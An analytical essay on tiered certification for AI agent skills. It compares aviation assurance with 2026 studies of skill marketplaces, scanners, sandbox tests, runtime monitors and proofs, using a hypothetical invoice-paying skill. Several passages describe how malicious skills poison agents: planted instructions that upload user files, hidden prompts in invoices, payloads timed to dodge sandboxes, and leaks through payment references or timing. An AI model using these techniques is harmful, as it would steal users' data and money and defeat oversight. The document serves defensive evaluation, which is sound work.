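Rushby gives a way to estimate how much of the record the levels could explain. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178's objectives concern whether software is correct, not how often it fails. Rushby connects the two by treating a level as evidence that the software may be perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Then:

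P(software fails) ≤ P(it is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Certification in effect sets the second factor to 1, the worst case, which treats imperfect software as certain to fail. Under that assumption, level A software can fail less than once in a billion hours only if the chance that it is imperfect is also less than one in a billion. Rushby doubts this. The software involved in the known incidents had flown for far less than a billion hours, so the true failure rate may be closer to one in 10 million hours, or worse.

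Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, but developers claim no credit for it under DO-178. Rushby thinks it plausible that this testing keeps the second factor below one in a thousand. The first factor could then be as high as one in 10,000, and the product would still be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. These are rough guesses, and Rushby admits to cutting corners in the mathematics. But on these numbers, level A would be 100,000 times less effective at ensuring perfection than the safety record seems to imply, and much of that record would be due to system testing.

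Pilots have also helped keep software failures from causing crashes. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* cites a Boeing 777 that pitched up near Perth in 2005 after an air data unit failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. With a less capable pilot, the plane might have crashed, disproving the claim that no crash has been due to software.

Rushby adds several other explanations. Investigators study every accident, and regulators change the rules in response. A small number of companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety. Aircraft designs change slowly, with 10 or 20 years between generations, so there is time to update the standards. Rushby worries that outsourcing is weakening some of these protections, which suggests that he does not think the levels are enough by themselves.

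A marketplace could adopt all of DO-178's objectives and still not get aviation's results, because agent tools have almost none of this support. ClawHub's catalog more than tripled within weeks in early 2026, and many of its publishers were unknown to everyone who installed their work.

Rare faults also occur more often when software runs on more devices. One error in Stroud's control system would occur if the program read a clock when only half of it had been updated. On one device, this would happen about once every 20 years, so testers would almost certainly miss it. Across 60 devices, it would happen about every four months. A fault with the same rate in a skill running on 100,000 computers would occur more than ten times a day.

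*The Efficacy of DO-178B* proposes an experiment that could separate the effect of the levels from other factors. One team would take an existing program, such as the OpenSSL encryption library, and verify it to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the additional work for B and A, recording the defects found and the effort required at each step. The author thought this achievable in 2014. It would take much less work with skills, many of which are only a few pages long, and a marketplace could run the experiment before deciding how many tiers to have.

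## What each tier would promise for an agent tool

A tier is useful only to someone who knows what it promises. Researchers proposed several tier systems for skills in 2026, and the top tier means "may act without asking" in one and "has a mathematical proof" in another. That difference matters for an imaginary skill called Pay Invoices, which reads PDF invoices from a folder, runs a script that matches them with a list of suppliers, and pays them through the user's bank.

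Its capability manifest, the declaration of what it may do, could use a vocabulary from Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*:

```
fs.read(/invoices)              read the invoices
fs.read(/suppliers.csv)         read the list of suppliers
spawn.proc(match.py)            run the matching script
net.egress(api.bank.example)    connect to the bank
pay(USD, 500)                   make payments of up to $500
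```

### Tiers that grade permission

In *SoK: Agentic Skills*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose four tiers. At Tier 1, the agent sees only the name and description of the Pay Invoices skill. At Tier 2, it also reads the instructions. At Tier 3, the skill can act, but the user approves each action or a sandbox restricts it. At Tier 4, the skill acts without asking, within preset limits and under monitoring.

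These tiers describe how much authority a skill has. A user who learns that Pay Invoices is at Tier 4 knows that it can spend money unsupervised, but not what justified that decision. Jiang and colleagues want runtimes to verify a skill's origin before raising its tier. They would also promote a skill from Tier 3 to Tier 4 after it has behaved reliably several times, and demote it after a single safety violation. Demotion depends on somebody noticing the violation. If `match.py` paid every invoice correctly but also sent a copy to a stranger, the skill could still be promoted to Tier 4.

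Tier 2 is also less safe than it sounds, because once the model has read the instructions, it may follow them using whatever tools it already has. Jiang and colleagues warn that Tier 2 then turns into Tier 3 unless the runtime separates reading from acting. If nobody supervises those tools, the result could be closer to Tier 4.

Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, tie permissions to evidence and propose four checks. G1 scans the skill for known vulnerabilities. G2 uses a language model to look for conflicts between the skill's stated purpose and its instructions. G3 runs the skill in a sandbox and records what it does, and G4 compares that record with the manifest.

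| Tier | Required checks | What the skill may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, unvetted | G1 | Use no tools |
| T2, community-reviewed | G1, G2 and a community audit | Use read-only tools with the user's confirmation; run no scripts |
| T3, organization-vetted | G1 to G3 and an administrator's approval | Use declared tools, some files and scripts, but no network |
| T4, vendor-certified | G1 to G4 and a vendor's review | Use all tools, scripts and the network |

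Pay Invoices has to contact a bank, so it needs T4. That tier would give it access to every available tool, although its manifest declares very few. The evaluator would have used G4 to confirm that the skill keeps to its manifest, but T4 wouldn't enforce that limit. T3 restricts skills to declared tools but doesn't require G4. No tier would therefore suit a company that wants a thoroughly checked skill to contact one bank and nothing else.

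Xu and Yan also contradict themselves about T1, saying in one place that a T1 skill's instructions reach the model and in another that only its name and description do. This matters because instructions alone can mislead an agent. They call the framework a proposal not yet validated empirically, and their text does mention limiting network destinations, so a real implementation might fix some of these problems.

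### When a human has to approve

Metere's levels of evidence about a skill are unverified, declared, tested and formal. The level determines when a human must approve an irreversible action, such as a payment. Whoever runs the agent sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't change it or edit the skill during the session.

Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action soon approve everything without reading it. Verification is meant to reduce the number of approval requests so that people pay attention to the rest.

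If Pay Invoices is unverified, the runtime requires approval for every payment. It moves up to "declared" when a signer on the operator's trusted list examines it and attests that its effects stay within the manifest. The runtime then approves the actions listed in the manifest automatically. Because `pay(USD, 500)` limits each payment to $500 but doesn't limit the total or the recipient, the skill could pay out $20,000 from a folder of 40 invoices without anyone seeing an approval request.

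"Tested" removes no further requests. It adds a trial before use, in which agents inclined toward destructive actions try to cause damage. It also adds a check during use. The runtime compares the changes it observes with its log of approved actions, and it ends the session unless the two match:

changes observed = irreversible actions approved and carried out

The runtime matches logged actions to actual ones by type and target. This catches a script that deletes a file without going through the runtime, a log entry for something that never happened, and an action on the wrong target. It doesn't catch a payment of $490 instead of $49 to the right supplier, because the comparison ignores the amount. Metere also acknowledges that the check can miss a skill that reads data and sends it out through a hidden channel, so a version of Pay Invoices that secretly copied invoices could reach "tested".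 The check finds a bad payment only after the money has been sent.

Passing the trial is stronger evidence about the runtime than about the skill. In Metere's experiments, the runtime automatically approved every request to delete or overwrite a file, and these runs passed because the log was accurate. A skill that openly requested a payment to a fraudster could likewise pass. "Tested" gives some assurance that a skill doesn't bypass the runtime, but very little assurance that its payments are sensible.

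The formal level requires a machine-checked proof that the skill's behavior stays within its manifest. The runtime treats a formal skill exactly like a tested one. In May 2026, Metere called the formal level aspirational.

This scheme therefore grants its biggest privilege, spending money without asking, at "declared", where the evidence is one signer's word. Metere's central argument is that a signature is not evidence of behavior, yet the runtime treats a signature the same whether the signer studied the skill for a week or glanced at it. This may be acceptable if the signer works for the company whose money is at stake, but it would be reckless on a public marketplace. A safer rule there would keep requiring approval for spending until someone independent had tried to make the skill misbehave.

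Automatic approval also gives publishers a reason to request more than a skill needs. Changing the manifest to `pay(USD, 50000)` would reduce interruptions while keeping the skill within its declared capabilities, so the signer would have to refuse to endorse such a manifest. A promise about the manifest is dependable only if the runtime blocks undeclared actions. Metere is unclear on this, since one passage says that the runtime blocks them and another says that a human can approve them.

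### Turning a score into a level

Bhardwaj takes a different approach in SkillFortify, a tool that analyzes skills without running them. It gives each skill four marks between 0 and 1. Provenance is about who published the skill and whether they signed it. Behavior is the result of the analysis, from 0 for critical violations of the skill's permissions to 1 for no findings. Community covers use, age and reviews, and history covers past vulnerabilities. The default score is a weighted average:

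score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behavior + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

A skill that scores below 0.25 is L0 ("unsigned"). L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75.

Suppose a famous company publishes Pay Invoices, thousands of people use it, and its record is clean, but the analysis finds that it critically exceeds its permissions. Its score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.70, which is 0.05 short of L3, "formally verified". A behavior mark of only about 0.17 (0.05 ÷ 0.3) would make up the difference. Reputation alone is enough to make the skill "community verified", although Bhardwaj says that skills at this level have passed a basic behavioral analysis.

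Other combinations also produce misleading names. The last two columns of this table compare the weighted average with a stricter rule, in which the lowest mark sets the level:

| Skill | Provenance | Behavior | Community | History | Level by average | Level by lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and popular, critical violations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | L2 (0.70) | L0 |
| Famous and popular, poor analysis | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | L3 (0.75) | L0 |
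| Anonymous and new, no findings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | L2 (0.50) | L0 |
| Known publisher, new, no findings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | L3 (0.80) | L0 |
| Famous and popular, past security incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | L3 (0.80) | L0 |
| Good in every respect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | L3 (0.80) | L3 |

The third skill is "community verified" with no users, if an empty record counts as a clean one. The fifth is "formally verified" even though it has past incidents and Bhardwaj's description of L3 includes a clean record. Scores also fall with time, so a skill with perfect marks would stop being "formally verified" after 29 days without an update.

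Broad manifests are a problem here too. SkillFortify checks whether a skill exceeds the permissions it declares, so a publisher can avoid that finding by declaring more permissions. SkillFortify also searches for patterns typical of known attacks, which would expose some skills whose publishers did this.

### Averages and weakest parts

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, a draft about scoring whole agents, criticizes linear averages because they let a high mark in one area make up for a low one in any other. Hood recommends that some marks act as gates, so that a low one dominates the result however good the others are.

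The levels of Common Criteria and DO-178C already work this way, because a developer can't make up for missing one requirement by exceeding another. Bhardwaj also uses a weakest-part rule, but only between a skill and the components it depends on. SkillFortify multiplies the skill's score by the lowest score among those components. If Pay Invoices and its PDF library each score 0.85, each would be L3 on its own, but the skill's final score is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which is L2. A weak library can therefore lower a skill's level, but popularity can still offset a failed analysis of the skill itself.

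Bhardwaj proves that new positive evidence never lowers a skill's score, and values this because it rewards developers for improving their work. Grading by the lowest mark has the same property, but it encourages developers less because they gain nothing by improving any other mark. For security that is usually right, since more good reviews shouldn't compensate for code that exceeds its permissions.

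However, applying the stricter rule to all four marks would be a mistake. As the table shows, it would put every new skill at L0 for lack of users, and publishers would then have a strong reason to fake users. The rule makes sense only for evidence the promise depends on. Nobody can promise anything about a particular version without identifying it, or about its behavior without examining it. Neither promise depends on popularity, so popularity shouldn't count toward the tier at all.

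A tier also needs a way to report that an examination was impossible. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) grades entire AI systems, and its lowest grade is for "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A grade like this would suit a remote MCP server whose operator won't show anyone its code. A buyer could then distinguish a server that failed the examination from one whose operator refused it.

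### Consequence and evidence

A single ladder of tiers can't describe both how much harm a skill can do and how thoroughly it has been examined, because a skill that can empty a bank account may have had no examination. Hood's draft separates an agent's tier, which is about verified identity, from its behavior score, so an agent can have the top tier and a score of only 0.30. But the top tier still makes an agent eligible for financial transactions, and its operator can qualify by proving control of a web domain and submitting a properly signed package. Other parties can choose whether to require a minimum score as well.

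Some proposals for entire deployments separate the two questions better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades only the evidence. An agent's profile is "asserted" if the firm only reports it, "validated" if the firm has tested it, and "verified" if someone independent has tested it. The level a firm needs depends on what it uses the agent for.

OSSASAI, an open security standard for agentic systems, bases the evidence it requires on the possible consequences. Self-assessment is enough at the lowest level, while the highest requires an independent assessment, yearly penetration tests and formal proofs. The procedure for choosing a level considers the network, the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and any regulations, but not whether the agent can spend money. A freelancer who runs Pay Invoices alone on a laptop could therefore end up at the lowest level,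 although a separate table of criteria does include the agent's tools and autonomy.

The following grid puts consequence and evidence on separate axes. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any published scheme. Each entry shows what the runtime would do when the agent tried to use the skill.

| Worst failure in this use | Tier 0: unexamined | Tier 1: stated | Tier 2: reviewed | Tier 3: attacked | Tier 4: proved |
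|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligible**, such as a wrong page number in a poetry index | Run in isolation | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| **Reversible**, such as a renamed file that the runtime can restore | Ask | Run, keep a backup | Run, keep a backup | Run, keep a backup | Run, keep a backup |
| **Irreversible but limited**, such as a $500 payment | Refuse | Ask | Ask | Run within a low daily limit | Run within a higher daily limit |
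| **Irreversible and severe**, such as a company's payroll | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Ask, and check separately | Ask, and check separately |

The skill's label would determine the column, and whoever deploys the skill would choose the row. If the list-sorting skill Tidy Columns had a Tier 2 label, it could run without restrictions for the poetry editor, but the payroll company's runtime would block it.

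The last row has no "run" entry, because even a perfect examination of a payroll skill can't establish that the salaries someone gave it are correct. The other boundaries are judgment calls. A company might reasonably let a reviewed skill make $20 payments by itself, or require a human to approve every payment even at Tier 4.

### The form of the promise

The promise in every cell of the grid would take the same form:

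*This exact version, in this runtime, stays within these capabilities, as shown by this evidence, until this date.*

The promise has to name the runtime because a manifest doesn't restrict a skill unless the runtime enforces it. The skill format's specification doesn't require a runtime to enforce the capabilities a skill declares, which Li and colleagues count among the format's most severe weaknesses. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examines eleven agent frameworks, eight of which let users configure when the agent must ask for approval. But SKILL.md enters the agent's workflow without validation or any record of which skill an instruction came from. Any framework that considered a skill's origin used it only to grant access. In such a runtime, a label could raise a user's confidence without restricting the skill.

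The value of the promise depends heavily on how narrow the capabilities are. Under the original manifest, Pay Invoices could send $500 to anyone, as often as it liked, and still stay within its capabilities. Metere allows runtimes to extend the vocabulary, so a better manifest might replace the last line:

```
pay(USD, 500, payee in /suppliers.csv, at most 2000 per day)
```

The manifest gives the skill no permission to change the supplier list. If the runtime enforces all this, the skill can lose at most $2,000 a day, and only to suppliers the user has already approved. This improvement requires a stricter promise but no further evidence about the skill. A scheme could require it by rejecting manifests that grant more permissions than the skill's stated purpose needs, much as a Protection Profile prevents developers from choosing their own requirements.

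If the runtime enforced the manifest perfectly, much of this promise could hold even for an unexamined skill. Evidence about the skill would still matter for what the runtime can't control, such as which invoice the skill pays or whether its instructions lead the agent to misuse another tool.

### Pay Invoices from Tier 0 to Tier 4

A Tier 0 tool comes with no promise. If a skill is called Pay Invoices, the user knows only that someone published it under that name. The runtime should block it from paying anything, whatever its rating or number of downloads.

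At Tier 1, the publisher has signed the exact version and its manifest, and the runtime enforces the manifest. The user may infer that the runtime will block a payment to an unlisted supplier and that nobody has altered the files since the publisher signed them, but not that anyone other than the publisher has read the skill. The runtime still prompts the user before each payment, and it can show the supplier's name and the amount from its own records so that the user doesn't have to rely on the skill's description of the payment.

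For Tier 2, an independent evaluator reads SKILL.md and `match.py` and compares every action in them with the manifest. The user may infer that a competent reader found no hidden purpose. But the evaluator hasn't shown how a model will respond to the instructions when an invoice is confusing or hostile. The grid therefore keeps the requests for approval at this tier, which Metere's "declared" level would drop.

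Tier 3 adds attacks. The evaluator installs the skill in the named runtime, connects it to a test bank account and tries to make it break its limits. One fake invoice might contain hidden instructions to the agent. Another might ask for $500.01, or give new bank details for a real supplier. If the attacks fail, the label could contain this promise:

```
Version        Pay Invoices 2.3, file fingerprint 7c1e…09ab
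Runtime        Example Runtime 5.0, one named model, no other tools
Capabilities   Reads invoices and the supplier list; contacts the bank;
               pays listed suppliers up to $500 each, $2,000 a day
Evidence       Independent reading; 400 attacks, none successful
Until          June 30, 2027
```

The user may infer that people who tried these attacks couldn't make the skill exceed its limits, but not that other attacks would fail. This is a reasonable basis for letting the skill pay small invoices unattended. The label also doesn't guarantee that each payment is correct. If a supplier sends the same $400 invoice twice, the skill could pay both without exceeding its limits.

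Tier 4 adds a machine-checked proof about `match.py` to Tier 3's requirements. Unlike a test on 400 strange invoices, a proof can cover every possible invoice. If the proof describes the script and the computer accurately, the user may infer that no invoice can make the script connect to another server. But the proof doesn't cover the agent. The script could correctly report that an invoice matches no supplier, and the model could still pay the supplier with the most similar name. Bhardwaj similarly limits SkillFortify's guarantees to a skill's code, configuration and metadata, because different models may interpret the same English instructions differently.

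### What no tier promises

Even at Tier 4, the skill may give bad advice. It could recommend paying every invoice on the day it arrives, leaving the user without enough money for rent, or say that a meal is tax-deductible when it isn't. Neither would be a forbidden action, because the capabilities govern what the skill does, not whether its advice is sound.

No tier guarantees honest content either. A listed supplier can bill for work it never did, and Pay Invoices may read that invoice without error. The skill's publisher can also mislead the user while staying within the manifest, for example by taking a commission to have the skill describe one supplier as cheaper than its competitors.

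Leaks are the hardest to exclude, because the skill needs to read private information and contact the outside world. Bank payments usually include a reference that the recipient can read. `match.py` could put one supplier's prices in the reference of a payment to a rival, and the runtime would process it as an ordinary payment to an approved supplier. A stricter manifest could restrict references to invoice numbers, but the script might then hide information in the order or timing of the payments. The agent could also remember an invoice and repeat its contents later through an email tool with its own permissions.

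Users would learn none of this from a label that showed only "Tier 3." A plain sentence would help more: "This tool can pay your listed suppliers up to $2,000 a day without asking you, and it doesn't check whether you owe them the money."

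## What evidence can support a tier

Tier 1 depends on a publisher's signature, Tier 2 on an independent reading, Tier 3 on attacks in a test environment and Tier 4 on a proof. Marketplaces rely mostly on automated scans, because no other kind of examination is cheap enough for tens of thousands of skills. In 2026 researchers measured how well several of these methods work, and the scanners did poorly.

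### Signatures

Because a signature shows only where a skill came from, it has no measured accuracy as evidence of good behavior.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a signature could have helped. Someone copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines. These told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. The original author's signature would have exposed the copy to anyone who knew to check for it. But the signature would still have been valid if the original author had added those lines before signing.

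Honest authors also publish skills that do more than users expect. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions a skill for controlling Roku televisions by a known maintainer of OpenClaw. The skill was genuine, but it also accepted commands through Telegram and a local channel, without clear access control or adequate disclosure.

Marketplaces already have plenty of information about who owns a tool. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 99.8% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June named an owner, but 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Signatures would make the owners' names harder to fake, but they wouldn't add any scrutiny of the skills themselves.

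### Two surveys of the same marketplaces

Yi Liu was the first author of two surveys that are easy to confuse. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, were malicious. Both teams collected skills from the same two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, about a month apart.

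The 26.1% in the vulnerability survey refers to 31,132 skills. The researchers started with 42,447 and removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and those whose source had disappeared. Bhardwaj is among those who wrongly apply the percentage to the original 42,447. The researchers' software searched for suspicious patterns, then used a language model to judge whatever it found.

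To measure the software's accuracy, two researchers examined 200 skills by hand and judged 63 vulnerable. The software flagged 60 skills, including 52 of those 63. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 52/60, or 86.7%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable skills it found, was 52/63, or 82.5%. Four of the eight false alarms were for legitimate security tools.

"Vulnerability" here includes deliberate attacks, careless code and anything else that could enable harm, such as not specifying which version of a library the skill downloads. Only 5.2% of skills had a pattern that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

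The malware survey required much more before it counted a skill:

| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Contained a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious in a sandbox | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

The 4.4% that looked suspicious is close to the other survey's 5.2%, so most of the gap between the headline figures comes from what each team counted and how much proof it required, rather than from a difference between the skills.

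The researchers observed malicious behavior in all 157 skills, which marketplaces later removed. The true number could be much higher. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant malware that hadn't activated during a 60-second test. If that rate held for all 4,130, the total would be roughly 4,000, or 4% of the collection. But they also report that most of the unconfirmed skills that had done something suspicious in the sandbox were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with so high a figure. Longer tests would be needed to narrow the range between 157 and 4,000.

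### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub shows results from several scanners, and Koc and colleagues compared three of them on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyzer searches text and code for dangerous patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess a skill's instructions and permissions.

VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, the static analyzer 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair of scanners.

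The scanners overlap little in what they flag, partly because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classed as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it classed as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that a marketplace needs several scanners. That may be right, but low overlap doesn't show that any of the alarms are correct. The review can't show this either, because a language model produced it after seeing the scanners' results.

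Xiong and Zhang compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two people with experience in software security examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, even if it didn't seem malicious.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its alarms that were correct | Share of acceptable skills that it passed |
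|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, 24% needed review, meaning that an expert would have questioned them. These figures are somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, which looks for malware and not for poor disclosure. They also cover only 276 skills, because the researchers could match few current listings to the exact files in their archive.

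Scanners often disagree about what is wrong even when they flag the same skill. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) compares scanner reports on 386 skills from the ClawHub marketplace and 317 known malicious skills. In both groups, about 80% of the risks reported for a skill came from only one scanner. *Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh.

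Some false alarms are predictable. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that a scanner repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access keys and contacting their own services. Pay Invoices has to do both to reach the user's bank. The library's developers have an interest in calling such alarms false, but they also report that a similar rule produced a genuine finding, which they fixed.

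A scanner can also look better than it is if researchers test it only on known malware. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick as the ClawHavoc campaign, telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A scanner that recognized only this trick could catch 86% of that collection.

Scans are still useful for blocking known malware and choosing which skills a person should examine first. But a clean scan is not enough evidence for Tier 2, which means that a competent reader found no hidden purpose.

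### Expert review

People can rule out many of a scanner's false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills. The researchers read all 620 and confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were new discoveries on three marketplaces that already scanned skills or claimed to check their security.

A reviewer can also ask whether a skill does what its description leads users to expect. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills they examined had functions nobody could have inferred from the description. They consider this comparison the most productive way to find malware. The comparison requires reading the instructions closely, because 84% of the problems they identified were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in scripts.

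These studies report how often expert reviewers agree, but not how often they are wrong, because they all treat expert judgment as the correct answer. In the malware survey, two reviewers who had logs of each skill's behavior reached a kappa of 0.89. In the vulnerability survey, the two researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill and disagreed about 34 of the 200. Most of those disagreements were about code that could have been either a normal feature or an attack.

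High agreement between reviewers can't rule out a mistake they both make. A certification scheme could measure such mistakes by planting backdoors in ordinary skills, mixing those skills into the evaluators' work and counting how many of the backdoors are found. The three lines added to the presentation skill would be a good test because they look like a sensible backup step.

Reviewers also run out of time. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub in which researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, but could not review everything their software had flagged. A Tier 2 label would be more informative if it stated who read the skill, which files they read and how long they spent.

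### Sandboxed testing

Running a skill can provide evidence that reading it can't. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspicious skills several times with different inputs, in an isolated container with fake passwords and access keys. They recorded each skill's network connections, file access and use of the operating system. If a calculator skill sends a fake password to an unknown server, that is strong evidence that it is malicious.

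A human still has to interpret less blatant alarms. Of the 762 skills that did something suspicious, reviewers confirmed only 157 as malicious. The rest included password managers and tools for testing a network's defenses, whose legitimate functions involve suspicious behavior.

The absence of suspicious behavior in a sandbox is much weaker evidence. One malicious skill, Stealth Ops, downloaded its harmful part only outside working hours, and only if it had administrator access on a computer that appeared to be in real use. An evaluator who tested it on a laboratory machine during working hours would have seen nothing suspicious. Other skills waited for a codeword, and some attacks store a payload in one session and run it in another. Evaluators can change the clock, disguise the container and test for longer, but they can't try every condition that an attacker might choose.

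The paper reports 99.6% precision for the whole process, from scan to human review. The test behind this figure, on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, was too easy. The malicious skills came from the 157 that the same process had already confirmed, and the harmless ones came from skills in which the scan had found nothing suspicious. The test therefore left out the password managers and security tools most likely to cause false alarms.

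Metere's "tested" level relies on a different test, the comparison of logged actions with actual changes. In the larger experiment, simulated agents proposed reading and overwriting files while the researcher varied the number of files, agents and rounds. There were 27 combinations, each with 200 random starting points and five scenarios, for a total of 27,000 runs. In 5,400 of them nothing went wrong. Each of the others contained one deliberate fault:

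- A change bypassed the runtime.
- The log recorded an action that never happened.
- An approved action failed silently.
- An approved action affected the wrong file.

The comparison detected all 21,600 faults and raised no false alarms. This shows the software works as designed, but the result was almost guaranteed because each fault creates the kind of mismatch the comparison looks for. The experiment also varied everything except the skill, so it is evidence about the runtime.

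The other experiment was less predictable. Models from ten families wrote 9,724 requests, about half of them attacks, for a system connected to Discord and Telegram. An unprotected system blocked none of the attacks. Metere's open-source runtime, which also scans for sensitive data, stopped 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate requests. With an added monitor for unusual behavior, it stopped 80.2% of the attacks but also 0.6% of the legitimate requests.

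Metere attributes the missed attacks to the attacking models, which sometimes refused to help or wrote malformed or harmless requests. The runtime caught every request that contained a recognizable fault, but these were again the kinds of fault it was built to detect. The comparison still misses hidden leaks and wrong content.

For Tier 3, an evaluator would need both kinds of test. Metere's tests can establish that the runtime's records are reliable. The evaluator must then attack the skill itself and check the content of its actions, including the amount of each payment.

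### A perfect score on 270 harmless skills

SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's analysis tool, comes closer to proof than the scanners on ClawHub. Bhardwaj tested it on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It flagged 250 of the malicious ones and none of the harmless ones, so its precision was 100% and its recall 92.6%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.926 ÷ 1.926 = 96.15%

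Even so, SkillFortify missed 20 malicious skills. Twelve of them relied on deceptive or conflicting names, which it can't recognize without a list of legitimate ones. It also did worse on MCP servers, where it caught 84% of the malicious examples, because a short configuration file gives it little to analyze.

The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks. If SkillFortify wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless skills, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 270, because 0.989²⁷⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't confidently exclude a false alarm rate as high as 1.1%. (Bhardwaj uses a slightly more cautious method, which gives an upper limit of 1.4%.)

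That would matter on a large marketplace, where malicious skills are rare. Suppose SkillFortify scanned the 98,380 skills in the malware survey, and only the 157 confirmed ones were malicious:

| | 157 malicious skills | 98,223 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 145 | Up to about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 12 | At least about 97,130 |

In the worst case, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct. The actual false alarm rate may be far lower, but 270 skills are too few to tell. To be confident that false alarms wouldn't outnumber real finds, Bhardwaj would need to test about 2,000 harmless skills without a false alarm. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common malware is. If the collection contained 4,000 malicious skills, nearly 80% of the alarms would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

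Real skills would also be a harder test. Bhardwaj generated the benchmark with a program that put one type of attack in each malicious skill and nothing malicious in the harmless ones. Real harmless skills often run commands and contact servers. On ClawHub, SkillSpector flagged about a third of the skills that the marketplace's own review classified as clean.

SkillFortify includes a check for skills that both encode data and contact an outside server, which was supposed to catch attacks that simple pattern matching would miss. Bhardwaj reports that the check raised 44 alarms, all about skills that pattern matching had already flagged.

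### What a proof leaves out

SkillFortify's main advantage over an ordinary scanner is a theorem. The tool divides what a skill can use into eight kinds of resource, such as files, the network and the command line. For each one it assigns a level of access: none, read, write or admin. A web address in the skill implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a request that sends data implies write access. SkillFortify then compares these inferred levels with those that the skill declares. If it finds no violation, the theorem guarantees for every resource and every run that:

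actual access ≤ inferred access ≤ declared access

An analysis with this property is called "sound". It may overestimate what a skill does, and so raise false alarms, but must never underestimate it. Engineers used the same general technique to prove that flight software for the Airbus A380 was free of certain runtime errors.

The guarantee is only as good as the description of the skill on which it rests, and SkillFortify's has large gaps:

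- **Hidden operations.** SkillFortify reasons about the commands and addresses it can find in the files. If a script joins "cu" and "rl" to make the name of a download program, or reads an address from another file, the operation is outside the theorem.
- **Destinations.** The network counts as one resource. If Pay Invoices declares that it sends data to a bank, sending the same data to a stranger requires no higher level of access.
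- **Deception.** A skill can have a misleading name or description and still stay within its declared access.
- **The model.** The theorem covers the skill's code, configuration and metadata, but not what a language model does after reading its instructions.

A more detailed proof could close the first two gaps for a small script. For `match.py`, the developer could specify exactly which files the script may read and prove that it never contacts a server. Such proofs are becoming easier to produce, but someone still has to check that the specification describes what the user wants.

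Better proofs about scripts won't close the last gap. Most of the problems reported in the malware survey were in the English instructions that the model reads.

### Instructions that a model interprets

Nobody can test aviation software exhaustively, so its developers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Suppose the Pay Invoices tool has the rule, "If an invoice matches no supplier, stop and ask the user." If the rule is in `match.py`, a reviewer can find the line that implements it and check that the tests covered both a match and a mismatch.

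If the same rule is in SKILL.md, no line of code implements it. The model processes the sentence together with the user's request, the invoice and anything else in its context, using billions of numbers learned in training. No known subset of those numbers implements only this rule. A reviewer who traces the rule to a sentence in the file therefore can't trace it further to the agent's behavior.

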